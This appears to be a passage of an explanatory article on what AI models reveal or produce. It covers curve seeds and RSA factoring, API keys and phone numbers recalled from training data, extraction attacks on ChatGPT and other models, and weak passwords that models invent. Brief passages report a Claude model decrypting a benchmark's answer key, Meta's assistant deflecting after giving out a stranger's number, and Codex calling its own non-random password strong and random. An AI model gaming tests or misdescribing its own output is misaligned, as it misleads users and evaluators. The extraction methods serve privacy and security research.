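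Valsorda found one undocumented reason why the NSA's program rejected candidates, but it doesn't explain every rejection. Across the six runs, 21 candidates still qualified, and only ten became published seeds. The published seeds for P-192, P-384 and P-521 were the first to qualify, but the program passed over one qualifying candidate for P-256 and three for P-224. Valsorda wonders whether a bug made one test give the wrong answer half the time, though he found no explanation that fits well.

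Four seeds for another family of curves gave dates in February 1984. Doubling the recorded times gives 17 April 1998, so Anthropic suggests that the program may have halved the clock reading. According to Antipov, the seed of one curve in that family, B-163, is still unexplained, as are the base points of four of the five main curves.

This does not help anyone forge a signature, because the seeds were always public and users' secret numbers do not come from them. If the NSA had used the same generator to make a secret key and started it from the clock, the discovery would have exposed the key, because there are few enough starting times that an attacker could try them all.

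The small number of possibilities also makes a deliberate backdoor less plausible. Someone who could choose any second in 1997 and 1998, and any of the first 16 suitable candidates after it, would have had about a billion options, or 30 bits of freedom. In 2017, Bernstein and Tanja Lange described how an agency might use 70 bits of freedom to find a curve in a hypothetical weak class. That would require about a trillion times as many options, and Valsorda considers their scenario completely ruled out.

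The finding does not rule out a weakness that affects elliptic curves in general. In December 2026 the NSA announced "recent discoveries" affecting the security of some systems in use. Wang (2026) identifies these systems as elliptic-curve cryptography in *Did AI rediscover a cryptographic attack NSA had known since 2015?* He suspects that the NSA had known of the weakness for years and made the announcement because language models could now find it. He offers this as speculation, and nothing connects the announcement with the origin of the seeds.

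### The RSA challenge numbers

With the curve seeds, the difficulty was finding the rule. In RSA, an older and still widely used system, everybody knows the rule and the difficulty is the amount of computing. An RSA public key contains a large number N that is the product of two secret primes:

N = p × q

Anyone who finds p and q, the two primes whose product is the RSA modulus, can calculate the private key. The RSA challenge numbers are products of two primes from a former contest, and researchers use them to measure how large a number people can factor.

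Cook (2026) reported in *New RSA number factored* that Eric Lu announced on 3 September 2026 that he had factored RSA-260, which has 260 decimal digits, or 862 bits. In *Bolo faktorizované RSA-260, k novému rekordu pomohli GPU a AI agenti*, kjfriedo reports that graphics processors and AI agents helped, and that Lu works for Cognition, a company that makes a coding agent.

The record lasted 16 days, until Stephen Weis of Anthropic used Claude to factor the 896-bit RSA-896 on 19 September. Weis was also on the team that claimed the bounty for the seeds. *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?* (Eisele, 2026) reports that he used Claude to adapt existing factoring software for GPUs, and that the job took ten days and about 30 GPU-years. That is an average of roughly 1,100 GPUs running at once. *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (Ivezic, 2026) adds that the job ran on idle machines.

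The language model could have recalled the factors of RSA-896 only if somebody had already found them and written them down, and nobody is known to have done so. The model helped prepare the software and GPUs did the arithmetic, so it didn't calculate the factors token by token either. *RSA-896* (Weis, 2026) gives both factors, and anyone can check them by multiplying them together, which takes a computer a tiny fraction of a second.

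The monitoring site *Is RSA broken?* describes the year's records as "faster engineering, not a math break". It estimates that RSA-2048, a challenge number as long as many keys in use today, is about 35 billion times harder to factor than RSA-896. Factoring it at the efficiency Weis achieved would take about a trillion GPU-years. For now, a model that produced the private half of a properly generated 2,048-bit RSA key would almost certainly have recalled or copied it.

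Anthropic also reported in March 2026 that a Claude model had used published material to decrypt a test's answer key. The OECD's *Claude Opus 4.6 Outsmarts AI Benchmark by Decrypting Answer Key* classes the event as a hazard because it had caused no actual harm.

### Who supplied the rule, and who did the work

The models contributed very different parts of the work behind the keys, the seeds and the factors, although all three are described as produced by AI.

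| Case | Source of the rule | Computing | Check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Windows 95 keys | Enderman, using a long-published format | ChatGPT, which failed at the division | Activating Windows 95 |
| Curve seeds | Claude, which identified a public generator | Code that Claude wrote and ran | Regenerating all 160 bits of each seed |
| RSA-896 | Published mathematics and existing software | GPUs running software that Claude had adapted | Multiplying the two factors |

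In each case people could check the result without asking whoever had created the original string. Valsorda did not have to trust Anthropic about the seeds, and Enderman did not need Microsoft to confirm a key. An easy check also lets a person or program try many candidates and discard the failures, so a model that was bad at arithmetic could still supply a working key. Only the service that issued an access token can check whether a candidate is live, and it can limit the number of attempts.

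Claude's work on the seeds and on RSA-896 was far more sophisticated than ChatGPT's work on the keys, but it gave access to nothing, because the seeds were never secret and RSA-896 was only a challenge number. ChatGPT produced the only working key, even though it could not divide, because Windows 95 accepts about one in seven strings in the right format.

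## Credentials recalled from training data

API keys are far harder to produce than Windows 95 keys. An API key is an access token that one company's program uses to log in to another company's service, for example to charge a payment card or rent computing power. Services generate most of these keys at random, so a model that writes a real one without copying it has almost certainly recalled it. According to Windows Central, the Windows 10 keys that ChatGPT produced in 2025 had already circulated on social media and forums, so ChatGPT probably recalled those too.

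### How keys get into training data

Programmers are supposed to store keys separately from their code, but typing a key into the code is often the quickest way to get a program working. Anyone who publishes the program publishes the key too. Deleting the key later often doesn't help, because code repositories normally keep earlier versions. GitGuardian's *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* counts 28.65 million new secrets in code that developers published on GitHub in 2025, 34 per cent more than the year before.

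Many of these secrets stay live for years. In January 2026 GitGuardian, a security company, retested secrets that had worked in 2022, and more than 64 per cent still worked. A model's training text may be a year or more old by the time people use the model, so a recalled key is dangerous only if its owner still hasn't revoked it.

Coding assistants may be increasing the number of secrets exposed in public code. Code changes made with Anthropic's Claude Code leaked secrets at a rate of 3.2 per cent, compared with 1.5 per cent for all public changes on GitHub. GitGuardian does not blame the tool alone, since developers decide what to publish.

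Websites can accidentally leak private keys. A developer typically keeps a private key in a settings file and refers to it by name in the code. Before the site goes online, a build tool packs the code into large JavaScript files, which every visitor's browser downloads. If the tool is misconfigured, it replaces the name with the key itself. One company mistakenly used a name beginning with PUBLIC for a private key, and the tool compiled the key into a script that anyone could read.

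In *Keys on Doormats*, Demir, Vekaria and colleagues (2026) searched about 10 million websites and found 1,748 live keys for 14 services. The keys stayed public for an average of 12 months. Most of the owners who replied had not known about the leak, but one developer had disguised a key to keep scanning tools from flagging it. This could also hide the key from software that removes keys from training data.

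Users also paste keys into chatbots. *WildCode Revisited* (2025) examines a collection of coding conversations, 111 of which contained real API keys. Users supplied the key in 84 of these, often the same key several times, so the 84 conversations contained only 34 different keys, some of which were still in use. Training data that includes such conversations may therefore contain keys that their owners never published in code or on a website.

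### Live keys in a web crawl

Many developers train language models on Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages. *Research finds 12,000 ‘Live’ API Keys and Passwords in DeepSeek's Training Data* (Leon, 2025) describes how the company Truffle Security searched the archive's December 2024 snapshot of 2.67 billion pages.

Truffle Security used twenty servers to scan 400 terabytes of data in 90,000 files. It ran its own scanner, TruffleHog, which looks for strings that resemble a known type of secret and then tries them on the services they seem to belong to. The company counted only secrets that allowed a successful login and found 11,908. These appeared on 2.76 million pages, about one in a thousand.

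Sixty-three per cent of these live secrets appeared on more than one page. One key for Walk Score, a service that rates how walkable an address is, appeared 57,029 times. Models memorize repeated text more easily, so the keys they are most likely to recall are often those that websites have already exposed most widely.

Despite the title, Truffle Security did not examine DeepSeek's training data, which is not public. Leon reasons that DeepSeek trains on Common Crawl and that Common Crawl contains live keys. But DeepSeek released its V3 model in the same month as the snapshot, so V3 must have learned mainly from older text. Developers also usually filter crawled pages heavily before training. The scan is good evidence that live keys are common in a popular source of training text, but it did not test whether any model had memorized one.

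Demir and colleagues criticise the count for not separating private keys from keys that their owners can safely publish, so it probably overstates the number of real leaks. They also object that it misses keys that reach a page only when the visitor's browser loads the JavaScript. This second objection matters less for training data. The key was in the page's initial HTML, which a crawl like this one mainly relies on, in only 5 per cent of the cases they found. Most of the others would be unlikely to reach a model through Common Crawl, though they could through a crawler that also collects scripts.

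### How many suggested keys were real

*Your Code Secret Belongs to Me* (2023) is the main early study of whether models repeat such keys. Yizhan Huang and four colleagues tested GitHub Copilot and Amazon CodeWhisperer, two assistants that suggest code while a programmer types. They took code from GitHub that contained keys of 18 types, removed the keys, and made 900 prompts from what was left. After the assistants filled the gaps, the researchers discarded malformed suggestions and searched public code for the rest.

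| | GitHub Copilot | Amazon CodeWhisperer |
|---|---|---|
| Suggestions | 8,127 | 736 |
| Well-formed credentials | 2,702 | 129 |
| Credentials found in public code | 200 | 18 |

Two-thirds of Copilot's suggestions and more than four-fifths of CodeWhisperer's failed the format check. Most of the strings that passed were probably invented too, since only 7 per cent of Copilot's and 14 per cent of CodeWhisperer's turned up in public code. Many keys have a fixed length and begin with the same few letters, which a model can learn to imitate without remembering any particular key. Overall, about one in 40 of each assistant's suggestions was a key that existed elsewhere.

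If a key is random, finding it in public code almost certainly means the model recalled it, even after 2,702 tries. But some well-formed strings are not random. A programmer who needs a dummy key may type consecutive letters and digits, and a model may guess the same sequence, so the 200 matches could include a few guesses. The search could also have missed recalled keys, because programmers may have deleted the code containing them after the assistant was trained. *Decoding Secret Memorization in Code LLMs Through Token-Level Characterization* (2024) studies how real and invented keys differ in the probabilities a model gives their tokens.

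Huang's team tested only three types of key, all for sandboxes, which are test environments kept apart from real money and data, so the 200 matches don't show how many keys work. Two keys worked, but both were examples from the documentation of the payment company Stripe and had never been secret. The assistants had presumably recalled them.

When Demir and colleagues tested strings from websites that looked like OpenAI or Amazon cloud keys, just under a fifth were live. For Stripe and the email service SendGrid, about two-fifths were. Most of the others were well-formed keys that somebody had already revoked or replaced. Applying those rates to Copilot's 200 matches gives a rough guess of 36 to 84 live keys. The true number could easily lie outside that range, because the 200 came from code instead of websites, included other types of key, and may have contained many published examples.

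### Newer models

Nobody appears to have repeated this study on the coding models of 2025 and 2026 with a count at each step. In the nearest equivalent, *Probing Privacy Leaks in LLM-based Code Generation via Test Generation*, Ge, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested three OpenAI models, including GPT-4.1, and two DeepSeek models. The OpenAI models produced an average of 181 plausible secret keys each. About 10 of these were found on GitHub, and 8 remained after two researchers read the surrounding code to rule out test data and made-up examples. For the DeepSeek models, the averages were 302, 8 and 6.

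By this count, 2 to 4 per cent of the plausible keys were real. This is lower than in the earlier study, but the percentages are not comparable, because Ge and colleagues used a language model to judge which keys were plausible and rejected any string with more than 100 matches on GitHub. The lower figure may therefore not mean that the models improved. Their prompts also contained fragments of realistic secrets, some from leaks they had confirmed in earlier rounds. A model could have copied these fragments, so some of the matches may not be recalled from training data.

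More recent models, including commercial ones, can still recall keys. *Practical Secrets Extraction against Black-box LLMs* (Zhao, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) shows three keys produced by Qwen3-27B, two by Claude Haiku 4.5 and one by GPT-Codex 5.3, all of which the researchers found on GitHub. How often models recall keys is unknown, because the six are selected examples and the paper does not report how many attempts failed.

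Five of the six keys were for DeepSeek's service. GitGuardian counted 113,000 leaked DeepSeek keys in 2025, so DeepSeek keys may have been common in the code that the models learned from. They may also be easier to memorize. Zhao and colleagues separately trained three small open models further on code containing 100 known keys for each of five services. When asked to complete similar code, the models returned on average 55 of the 100 Google keys and 45 of the DeepSeek keys, but only 9 of the OpenAI keys, so they often failed to reproduce keys they had just been trained on.

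All these researchers set out to obtain keys. The risk seems much lower for most programmers, who only want working code. In *Malicious and Unintentional Disclosure Risks in Large Language Models for Code Generation*, Rabin, McGregor and Judd (2025) studied two versions of OLMo-7B, a small model whose training data is public, so they could compare its output with that data instead of using GitHub as a substitute. On ordinary programming and mathematics tasks, neither version reproduced any secret keys from its training data.

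Rabin and colleagues also prompted the models with pieces of training code from which they had removed a key, email address or phone number. They counted an attempt as a success only if the model supplied the exact missing item. With ten attempts per prompt, the newer version succeeded on 2.4 per cent of prompts. Larger models generally memorize more, so the rates for a small model may understate how often the assistants that programmers now use would recall such items.

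### Testing a key means using it

For ethical reasons, most of this research checks whether recalled keys exist but not whether they work. Testing a key means logging in to a stranger's account without permission. Huang's team tested only sandbox keys, and Zhao and colleagues tested none of the six keys they had obtained from commercial models. The number of live private keys that current models can recall is therefore unknown.

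Both Truffle Security and Demir and colleagues did test the keys they found on websites. Demir and colleagues used only requests that change nothing, such as one that looks up which account an Amazon cloud key belongs to. They recorded whether Amazon accepted the key but did not read the response. They had also checked the scanner's code to make sure its requests were harmless.

The researchers also listed the repositories that each of 119 live GitHub tokens could open. There were 9,720, of which 4,270 were private. This shows how much damage a single leaked token can do, but it also involved more use of other people's credentials than simply checking whether the tokens worked.

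The argument for testing is that researchers can then warn the owners of live keys without sending everyone else false alarms. Demir and colleagues sent 9,746 emails, more than half of which bounced. Within two weeks, half of the exposed keys had disappeared from the websites, but owners had revoked only about a quarter of the live ones. Removing a key from a page doesn't remove copies in web archives or in a model that has already memorized it.

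Truffle Security contacted the companies that had issued the most keys rather than some 12,000 website owners, many of whom would not have known what an API key was. Together, Truffle and the companies revoked or replaced several thousand keys. Researchers could also report keys that a language model produces to the companies that issue them. The issuer can look up a key in its own records, so nobody has to log in as the customer.

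## Phone numbers and email addresses that turn out to be real

Phone numbers and email addresses are much easier to guess by chance than API keys. The format of a country's phone numbers is public, and many well-formed numbers belong to somebody. Many email addresses are a person's name followed by the name of a popular service. The surrounding text may also reveal part of the number or address. A chatbot can therefore produce a stranger's real number without having memorized it, and it is often impossible to tell whether the number was memorized.

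### A rail helpline that was a private number

In June 2025 a British record shop worker asked Meta's AI assistant in WhatsApp for the helpline of the train company TransPennine Express. It gave him the mobile number of a man unconnected to the company. The Guardian's *‘It’s terrifying’: WhatsApp AI helper mistakenly shares user’s number* (2025) reports that the assistant tried to change the subject when challenged. The assistant also wrote that it had generated the number from patterns, though a model's account of its own output is weak evidence. Meta pointed out that the number was on a public website and had the same first five digits as the real helpline.

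The model may have recalled the man's number from a copy of that website in its training data and attributed it to the wrong owner. It may have recalled only the first five digits of the helpline's number correctly, got the rest wrong, and produced the man's number by accident. Or it may have guessed the whole number, starting with a common prefix for British mobile numbers. If the assistant searched the web before answering, it could also have copied the number from a page.

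The web listing suggests that the model recalled the number, while the shared digits suggest that it garbled the helpline's number. But the model could have started to write the helpline's number and switched after five digits to a memorized number that begins the same way, which would explain both the listing and the shared digits.

Luck could explain both facts too. British mobile numbers have eleven digits, so five fixed digits leave a million possible endings. Nobody has published the figures needed here, but if a fifth of those numbers were live and a tenth of the live ones appeared somewhere on the web, one wrong ending in 50 would produce a live number that is also on a website.

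People ask Meta's assistant a great many questions, and newspapers mostly hear about the wrong numbers that reach a real person, so the only coincidence left to explain is that this live number was also listed on the web. On these figures, a web listing is ten times likelier if the assistant recalled or copied the number than if it garbled or invented it. Someone who initially thought a garbled or invented number 20 times likelier than a recalled or copied one should still favour garbling or invention by two to one. Meta could narrow this down with its training data and logs, which outsiders don't have.

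### One number for many businesses

A Spanish case is harder to explain by chance. Pérez Colomé (2026), in *El extraño caso del hombre cuyo número de teléfono la IA no…*, reports that strangers contacted an engineer named Fernando at least eight times between August and October because they thought his mobile number belonged to a business. They were trying to reach an online pharmacy, a clinic, a bicycle shop and a car-cleaning firm, among others. Where Fernando could trace the mistake, the number had usually come from Google's Gemini Flash. In one case, ChatGPT had given it to a Russian man who wanted to work as a restaurant cook.

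Suppose 50 million Spanish mobile numbers are live and chatbots scatter their wrong numbers evenly among them. For us to expect even one person to get eight misdirected contacts, the average would have to be about 0.43 per person. About a third of Spain's phone owners would then have had at least one misdirected contact in those three months, and there is no sign of anything like that. The chatbots must have produced Fernando's number more often than others for some reason.

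*ChatGPT y Gemini dan por error el móvil de un particular* (Elia, 2026) includes two experts' possible explanations for the error. Linda Petrini, who studies AI safety, thinks the chatbots may be retrieving a number that certain web pages associate with businesses. Fernando, who has had the number since 2021, suspects that a company used it before him. José Hernández-Orallo, a professor at the Polytechnic University of Valencia, suggests that the model may generate the number without retrieving it from any particular business record. Models make some mistakes more often than others, so the same wrong number can come up repeatedly.

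Google's and OpenAI's chatbots both gave out the number, which favours Petrini's explanation, because a quirk in one company's model would be unlikely to appear in the other's. However, an old listing for one company would not explain why the chatbots gave the number for a pharmacy, a restaurant and a car-cleaning firm. That would require a source that listed the number for many businesses, such as a badly filled-in directory. Both models may also have learned the same tendency from overlapping training text. According to Elia, the cause is still unknown.

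### Asking for a particular person

In the British and Spanish cases, people asked for a business's number and reached an arbitrary person. Chance plays a much smaller role when a chatbot gives a particular person's own number. In May 2026 Eileen Guo reported in MIT Technology Review that chatbots were giving out people's real phone numbers. Her article covers research by Yael Eiger, Meira Gilbert and Anna-Maria Gueorguieva into how people can use chatbots to find personal information, according to a notice from the University of Washington Security and Privacy Research Lab, *AI Chatbots Are Giving Out People’s Real Phone Numbers* (2026).

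Gizmodo's *ChatGPT Gave Out My Address and Phone Number* (2026) reports that ChatGPT gave an address and phone number for the article's writer that were both real but out of date. A random guess would almost never match somebody's former phone number, so ChatGPT must have recalled it from training data or copied it from a web page. The age of the details doesn't show which, because old pages can survive both on the web and in training data.

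Email addresses are different, because a person's name may be enough to work out most of the address.

### How much the prompt gives away

Luo and colleagues tested how far such cues explain the personal data that models produce. They used three multilingual models trained on mC4, a public collection of web text. They took passages from it in 32 languages that contained a name, an email address and a phone number. They gave each model the 100 tokens before an address or number, had it write the most likely continuation, and counted a hit if the continuation contained the exact address or number.

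They then measured how much of the target *s* was already in the prompt *p*:

c(s, p) = LCS(s, p) ÷ |s|

Here LCS is the length of the longest unbroken run of characters that the prompt and the target share, and |s| is the length of the target. Spaces and punctuation don't count. If a prompt contains the first eight digits of a nine-digit membership number, the overlap is 8 ÷ 9, or 0.89. For an email address, Luo and colleagues calculated the overlap separately for the parts before and after the @ sign, then averaged the two, weighted by length.

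| Model size (parameters) | Target | Hits | Hit rate | Average overlap, hits | Average overlap, misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13 billion | Email | 527 | 1.08% | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| 13 billion | Phone | 118 | 0.23% | 0.85 | 0.18 |
| 1.3 billion | Email | 364 | 0.75% | 0.89 | 0.50 |
| 1.3 billion | Phone | 91 | 0.19% | 0.84 | 0.18 |
| 560 million | Email | 111 | 0.23% | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| 560 million | Phone | 17 | 0.03% | 0.89 | 0.18 |

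The models rarely succeeded, and when they did, the prompt usually contained most of the answer. A phone number with its country code has about 12 digits, so an overlap of 0.85 leaves about two digits to find, which a random guess would get right one time in 100. Many of the prompts that led to phone hits contained a fax number or an extension that differed from the target by only a digit or two. Half of the largest model's phone hits were in French passages, which contained many nearly identical numbers.

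When the researchers looked only at prompts with an overlap below 0.5, the hit rate fell to almost zero in every language.

The larger models scored more hits, but this doesn't show that they had memorized more, because larger models are also better at continuing a pattern.

In another test, the models had to supply a person's email address or phone number when given the name and sometimes the other contact detail. The largest model got 172 email addresses right, a success rate of 0.06 per cent. Of these, 143 were Gmail addresses, and most closely followed the person's name. The model had also completed only three of the 172 from the original text. Apparently, it had combined names with a popular email service and happened to be right, as a person guessing might be.

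None of the three models produced a correct phone number when given only a name. When the prompt also contained the email address, the largest model got 12 right, all in Russian, and each of those addresses included the digits of the phone number. If current chatbots behave similarly, ChatGPT probably found the Gizmodo writer's old number on a web page. But current chatbots run on much larger models, so this is only weak evidence.

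### Does a cue rule out recall?

A model may have memorized a number even when the prompt overlaps heavily with it. But if the prompt contains eight of a membership number's nine digits, a correct answer is little evidence of memorization, because the model could have produced it without having memorized the number.

Luo and colleagues therefore also tested the models on 16,826 examples with email addresses and phone numbers that were not in the training data. If training on an address or number had made it much easier to produce, the models should have done better on the ones in the training data. They did about equally well on both sets at each level of overlap. This is close to the counterfactual test for recall, but it compares different addresses and numbers instead of removing one from the training data and retraining the model. An average over thousands of examples could also hide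 a few that the models had memorized.

A few of the phone numbers and email addresses do seem to be real. The paper's appendix lists an English phone number that the largest model completed with an overlap with the prompt of only 0.20, and an email address from a Belarusian passage with an overlap of zero. The model is unlikely to have guessed the phone number by luck. If nine digits were missing, a random guess would have one chance in a billion of being right, and the researchers made only about 50,000 attempts at phone numbers. The model probably recalled it, unless the prompt contained the digits in several separate pieces, which the overlap measure would miss because it counts only the longest unbroken match.

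The researchers also asked the models to list phone numbers or personal email addresses, giving them no name and at most a country code. About 0.28 per cent of the largest model's phone numbers, 2,074 in all, were real. Some of these may have been lucky guesses, since random picks from a billion possible numbers would match that rate if 2.8 million of them counted as real. The rate for email addresses was 0.29 per cent, and the output often included general addresses, such as those beginning with "info@". Membership inference, which uses a model's confidence to estimate whether it trained on a text, did little better than chance.

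All three models are small and old by current standards. Luo and colleagues also did not use attacks designed to extract personal data, or study what models learn during further training to be assistants. Their results show that earlier tests could count pattern completion as memory, but they don't establish how many phone numbers a current commercial model has memorized.

### When most of the personal data was real

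Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023) got a very different result with ChatGPT in *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*. They made it write out passages of its training text and searched 15,000 of its outputs for strings that looked like personal data, including phone numbers, email addresses, postal addresses, names and birthdays. They then looked for these strings in nine terabytes of web text they had collected as a substitute for OpenAI's training data.

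About 2,500 outputs, or 16.9 per cent of the total, contained personal data that was in the collection. They made up 85.8 per cent of the outputs that seemed to contain personal data.

ChatGPT may not have recalled all of this data. A common name could match by chance, and ChatGPT might recite a person's name and then correctly guess their email address. But invented phone numbers would rarely match. The prompts also contained no personal data to copy, so the overlap with the prompt was essentially zero by Luo and colleagues' measure, and controlling for it would not eliminate this result.

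The closest comparison in Luo and colleagues' work is the request for a list, where about 0.3 per cent of the strings were real. They counted individual strings and Nasr and colleagues counted whole outputs, but this could hardly explain such a large gap. A more likely reason is that ChatGPT was already reciting web pages in Nasr and colleagues' study, so it could reproduce contact details from pages it had memorized. A model asked only for phone numbers has no particular page to continue, so it mostly makes them up.

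Ordinary prompts can miss much of what a model has memorized. Nasr and colleagues gave ChatGPT the 1,000 longest memorized passages they had obtained from it, leaving off the last 50 tokens of each. It completed only 3.5 per cent exactly and came close on another 4 per cent. A related OpenAI model not designed for conversation completed 75 per cent of the same passages. The researchers think the training that turns a model into a well-behaved assistant probably explains ChatGPT's low score.

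This explains only part of the disagreement. Luo and colleagues did not test chat assistants, so assistant training cannot have hidden what their models had memorized. ChatGPT's model may have memorized more. Nasr and colleagues speculate that OpenAI trained it on the same text many times. The choice of text also matters. Nasr and colleagues started from passages that ChatGPT had already reproduced, while Luo and colleagues chose passages that contained personal data, whether or not a model had memorized them.

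Running both tests on one large model with public training data would help reconcile the results. The researchers would have to measure how much the contact details overlap with both the prompt and everything the model had already written, since a model can guess an email address from a name it has recited. They could then compare contact details from the training data with similar ones the model had never seen.

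Neither result settles the WhatsApp case. The real helpline number and the man's number share only five of eleven digits, an overlap of 0.45. Even if the helpline number was in the model's context, it would explain the first five digits of the man's number but not the other six.

### The owner gets the calls either way

Fernando gets the calls whether Gemini found his number on an old web page or made it up. Belanger (2025), in *To avoid admitting ignorance, Meta AI says man’s number is a company helpline*, compares such mistakes with the misdialled calls people get when their number is one digit away from a popular restaurant's. However, a chatbot can give the same wrong number to many people who have no reason to doubt it, whereas a misdialled call is one caller's slip.

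The callers can be harmed too. One woman sent Fernando her name, her profile photo and a description of the gynaecological treatment she wanted, because she thought he was a clinic. He blocked her straight away, but someone else might have misused the information.

A phone number is also harder to replace than an API key, because the owner has to give the new one to friends, employers, banks and everyone else who uses it. The new number may have had a previous owner too. If Fernando is right that a company once used his number, he inherited the problem when he got it.

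The OECD's *Meta AI Chatbot on WhatsApp Leaks Private Phone Number in Privacy Breach* (2025), an entry in its monitor of AI incidents, treats the British case as a breach of privacy, although nobody has established where the number came from. This seems reasonable, since a stranger could call the man whether the model recalled his number or generated it. Recall adds a danger if the model has also memorized whose number it is, because somebody could then use the model to find and harass a particular person.

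How the chatbot produced the number matters more when the owner tries to stop the calls. If it copied the number from a website, getting the website corrected may be enough. If it reproduced the number from its training data, the developer could remove the listing before training the next model. But if it made the number up, there may be no record to delete, and a legal right to have personal data erased may not help the owner much.

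## Passwords and keys that models invent and people then use

Most of the working keys and phone numbers described so far existed before a model wrote them. A model can also make up a string that somebody then sets as the password for a database. Nobody leaked that password, and no published rule produces it, but anyone who asks the same model for a password may get the same one.

A password or key invented by a model can come into use only where the owner chooses the secret. That includes most passwords and the secrets that web applications use to sign the tokens that keep people logged in, but not API keys that a service generates for its customers.

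### Fifty requests for a password

In *Vibe Password Generation* (February 2026), the cybersecurity firm Irregular asked Claude Opus 4.6 for a password in 50 separate conversations and got only 30 different ones. One came up 18 times, three came up twice each, and the other 26 came up once each. Two conversations picked at random from the 50 had about a 13 per cent chance of producing the same password.

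Each password looked strong, with about 16 characters mixing uppercase and lowercase letters, digits and symbols. Several password-strength calculators estimated that one of them had around 100 bits of entropy. These calculators evaluate one string at a time, so they cannot detect that the model repeats itself.

None of the 50 passwords repeated a character, perhaps because repetition looks less random. But about 84 per cent of random 16-character passwords drawn from a set of 70 characters contain a repeat.

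GPT-5.2 repeated passwords less often. Among the first suggestions from 50 conversations, only one password appeared twice. But nearly all the passwords began with the same letter, and almost half of those also had the same second character. Gemini 3 Flash also repeatedly used the same few openings.

Irregular used Claude through Amazon's cloud service, without the standing instructions that Anthropic gives the model in its own app, so app users may see different frequencies.

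### 27 bits instead of 98

If each character is a random choice from 70, it contributes log₂ 70, or 6.13 bits, and 16 characters contribute about 98. To estimate the entropy of Claude's passwords, Irregular counted how often each character appeared at each position and put the frequencies into the standard entropy formula. One letter opened 52 per cent of the passwords and another opened 18 per cent, so for the first character:

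−0.52 log₂ 0.52 − 0.18 log₂ 0.18 − … ≈ 2.08 bits

Adding up all the positions gave about 27 bits.

For GPT-5.2, the researchers could use the model's own probabilities, because OpenAI's service returns them for the five most likely tokens at each step. A token in these passwords is usually a single character. The researchers grouped all other characters as a sixth option and calculated the entropy at each step of one 20-character password. Most characters had less than 1 bit, and the model gave one of them a probability of 99.7 per cent. The total was about 20 bits.

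| Password | Entropy | Equally likely possibilities | Time to try them all at a billion a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 random characters | 98 bits | 3 × 10²⁹ | 10 trillion years |
| Claude Opus 4.6, 16 characters | about 27 bits | 134 million | 0.13 seconds |
| 20 random characters | 123 bits | 8 × 10³⁶ | 3 × 10²⁰ years |
| GPT-5.2, 20 characters | about 20 bits | 1 million | 0.001 seconds |

The 71 missing bits in Claude's case reduce the number of possibilities by a factor of 2⁷¹, or about 2 × 10²¹. (The times assume that nothing limits the number of attempts, and many login pages do limit them.)

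These estimates are rough. Fifty passwords are too few to show all 70 characters at every position, so the counting method would give only about 80 bits even for 50 truly random passwords. This lowers Claude's score, but adding up the positions raises it, because that ignores how much the early characters determine the later ones. The GPT-5.2 figure comes from a single password, and lumping the unlikely characters together lowers it somewhat. These errors are far too small to explain a gap of 71 or 100 bits.

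The larger problem is that 27 bits is an average. *That Was Then, This Is Now* (2019), a study of password managers, calls this kind of entropy useful for random passwords but a bad measure for ones that people choose, and Claude's passwords are more like the ones people choose. The min-entropy, which depends only on the probability of the most likely password, is −log₂ 0.36, or about 1.5 bits. With only 50 samples, the true frequency of that password could be from about a quarter to a half, but even a quarter would give just 2 bits.

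### Why a higher temperature doesn't help

Temperature is a setting that makes unlikely tokens more or less likely before the software picks one. If the model gives token *i* the probability pᵢ, then at temperature T the software uses:

pᵢ(T) = pᵢ^(1/T) ÷ Σⱼ pⱼ^(1/T)

A temperature of 1 leaves the model's probabilities unchanged. Lower temperatures favour the most likely tokens, and higher ones make the probabilities more even.

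Irregular ran its main test at a temperature of 0.7. At 0, Claude gave its most common password ten times out of ten. At 1.0, the highest value Anthropic allowed, that password still came up twice in ten attempts. A higher temperature would not have added much variety. If one character has a probability of 99.7 per cent and one other character has the remaining 0.3 per cent, the first still gets about 95 per cent at a temperature of 2.

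In *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs*, Gu, De and colleagues (2026) asked models for random numbers and raised the temperature as high as 10. The numbers still failed tests of randomness, and the models often stopped answering in the requested form.

Their results also suggest that much of the bias comes from the later training that turns a model into an assistant. When asked for a random digit, the finished version of Qwen3-8B, a small open model, gave one digit a 66 per cent probability, while the version without that training gave no digit more than 14 per cent.

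### Agents that choose passwords unasked

A person who asks a chatbot for a password knows where it came from, but coding agents often need one partway through another task, such as setting up a database, and the developer may never look at the file that contains it. Irregular also saw OpenAI's browser agent, ChatGPT Atlas, make up a password while registering an account on a website.

Coding agents can run commands, so they could easily get a password from a proper random generator. Whether they did so depended on the model and the wording of the request. Claude Code usually wrote the password itself when it ran on Opus 4.5, and usually called a generator when it ran on Opus 4.6. But asking it to "suggest" a password instead of "generate" one could reverse this. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, sometimes called a generator and sometimes wrote its own password, which it described in its reasoning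 as strong and random. Some agents used a generator when asked for a *secure* database server but not when asked for a database server. Irregular describes this behaviour with examples and words like "typically", but gives no counts.

Rashidi (2026), in *Open-Source Intelligence for Code Provenance*, found a similar effect of context. He gave nine open-weight models security-related programming tasks that people had answered on the forum Stack Overflow. A check for secrets typed directly into the code flagged 36 per cent of the models' answers and none of the human ones. The difference is partly because he told the models to write a complete solution, which needs a value where the secret goes, while a forum answer can leave it blank. When the task was specifically about loading a secret, all the models' answers fetched it from outside the code.

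### The same secrets in thousands of applications

Invicti's *Security issues in vibe-coded web applications* (2025) examines such secrets across 20,656 web applications. Invicti, which sells a website security scanner, generated the applications with models including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. It varied the theme, programming language and framework in the prompts, and nobody edited the results.

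Many of the applications contained ready-made signing secrets and database passwords, and each model reused its own set. The most common value appeared in 1,182 applications, or nearly 6 per cent, and several models produced it. The applications also shared a small number of example logins. Anyone who knows an application's signing secret can forge a login token for any user, including an administrator.

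Invicti requested these applications for a test, so the study does not show how many real websites have the problem. A developer might replace the secrets before putting a site online. But Invicti asked for "production-ready" applications, and a developer who believes that description may not check.

The code was otherwise better than Invicti expected. It contained few of the classic flaws that let attackers tamper with database queries, and hardcoded secrets were among the most common remaining weaknesses.

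### Do independent tests agree?

Irregular and Invicti sell security services, so they have a commercial interest in reporting new dangers. But Irregular published 50 passwords from each of the three models in its main tests, and Invicti published the applications, so anyone can check the repetition.

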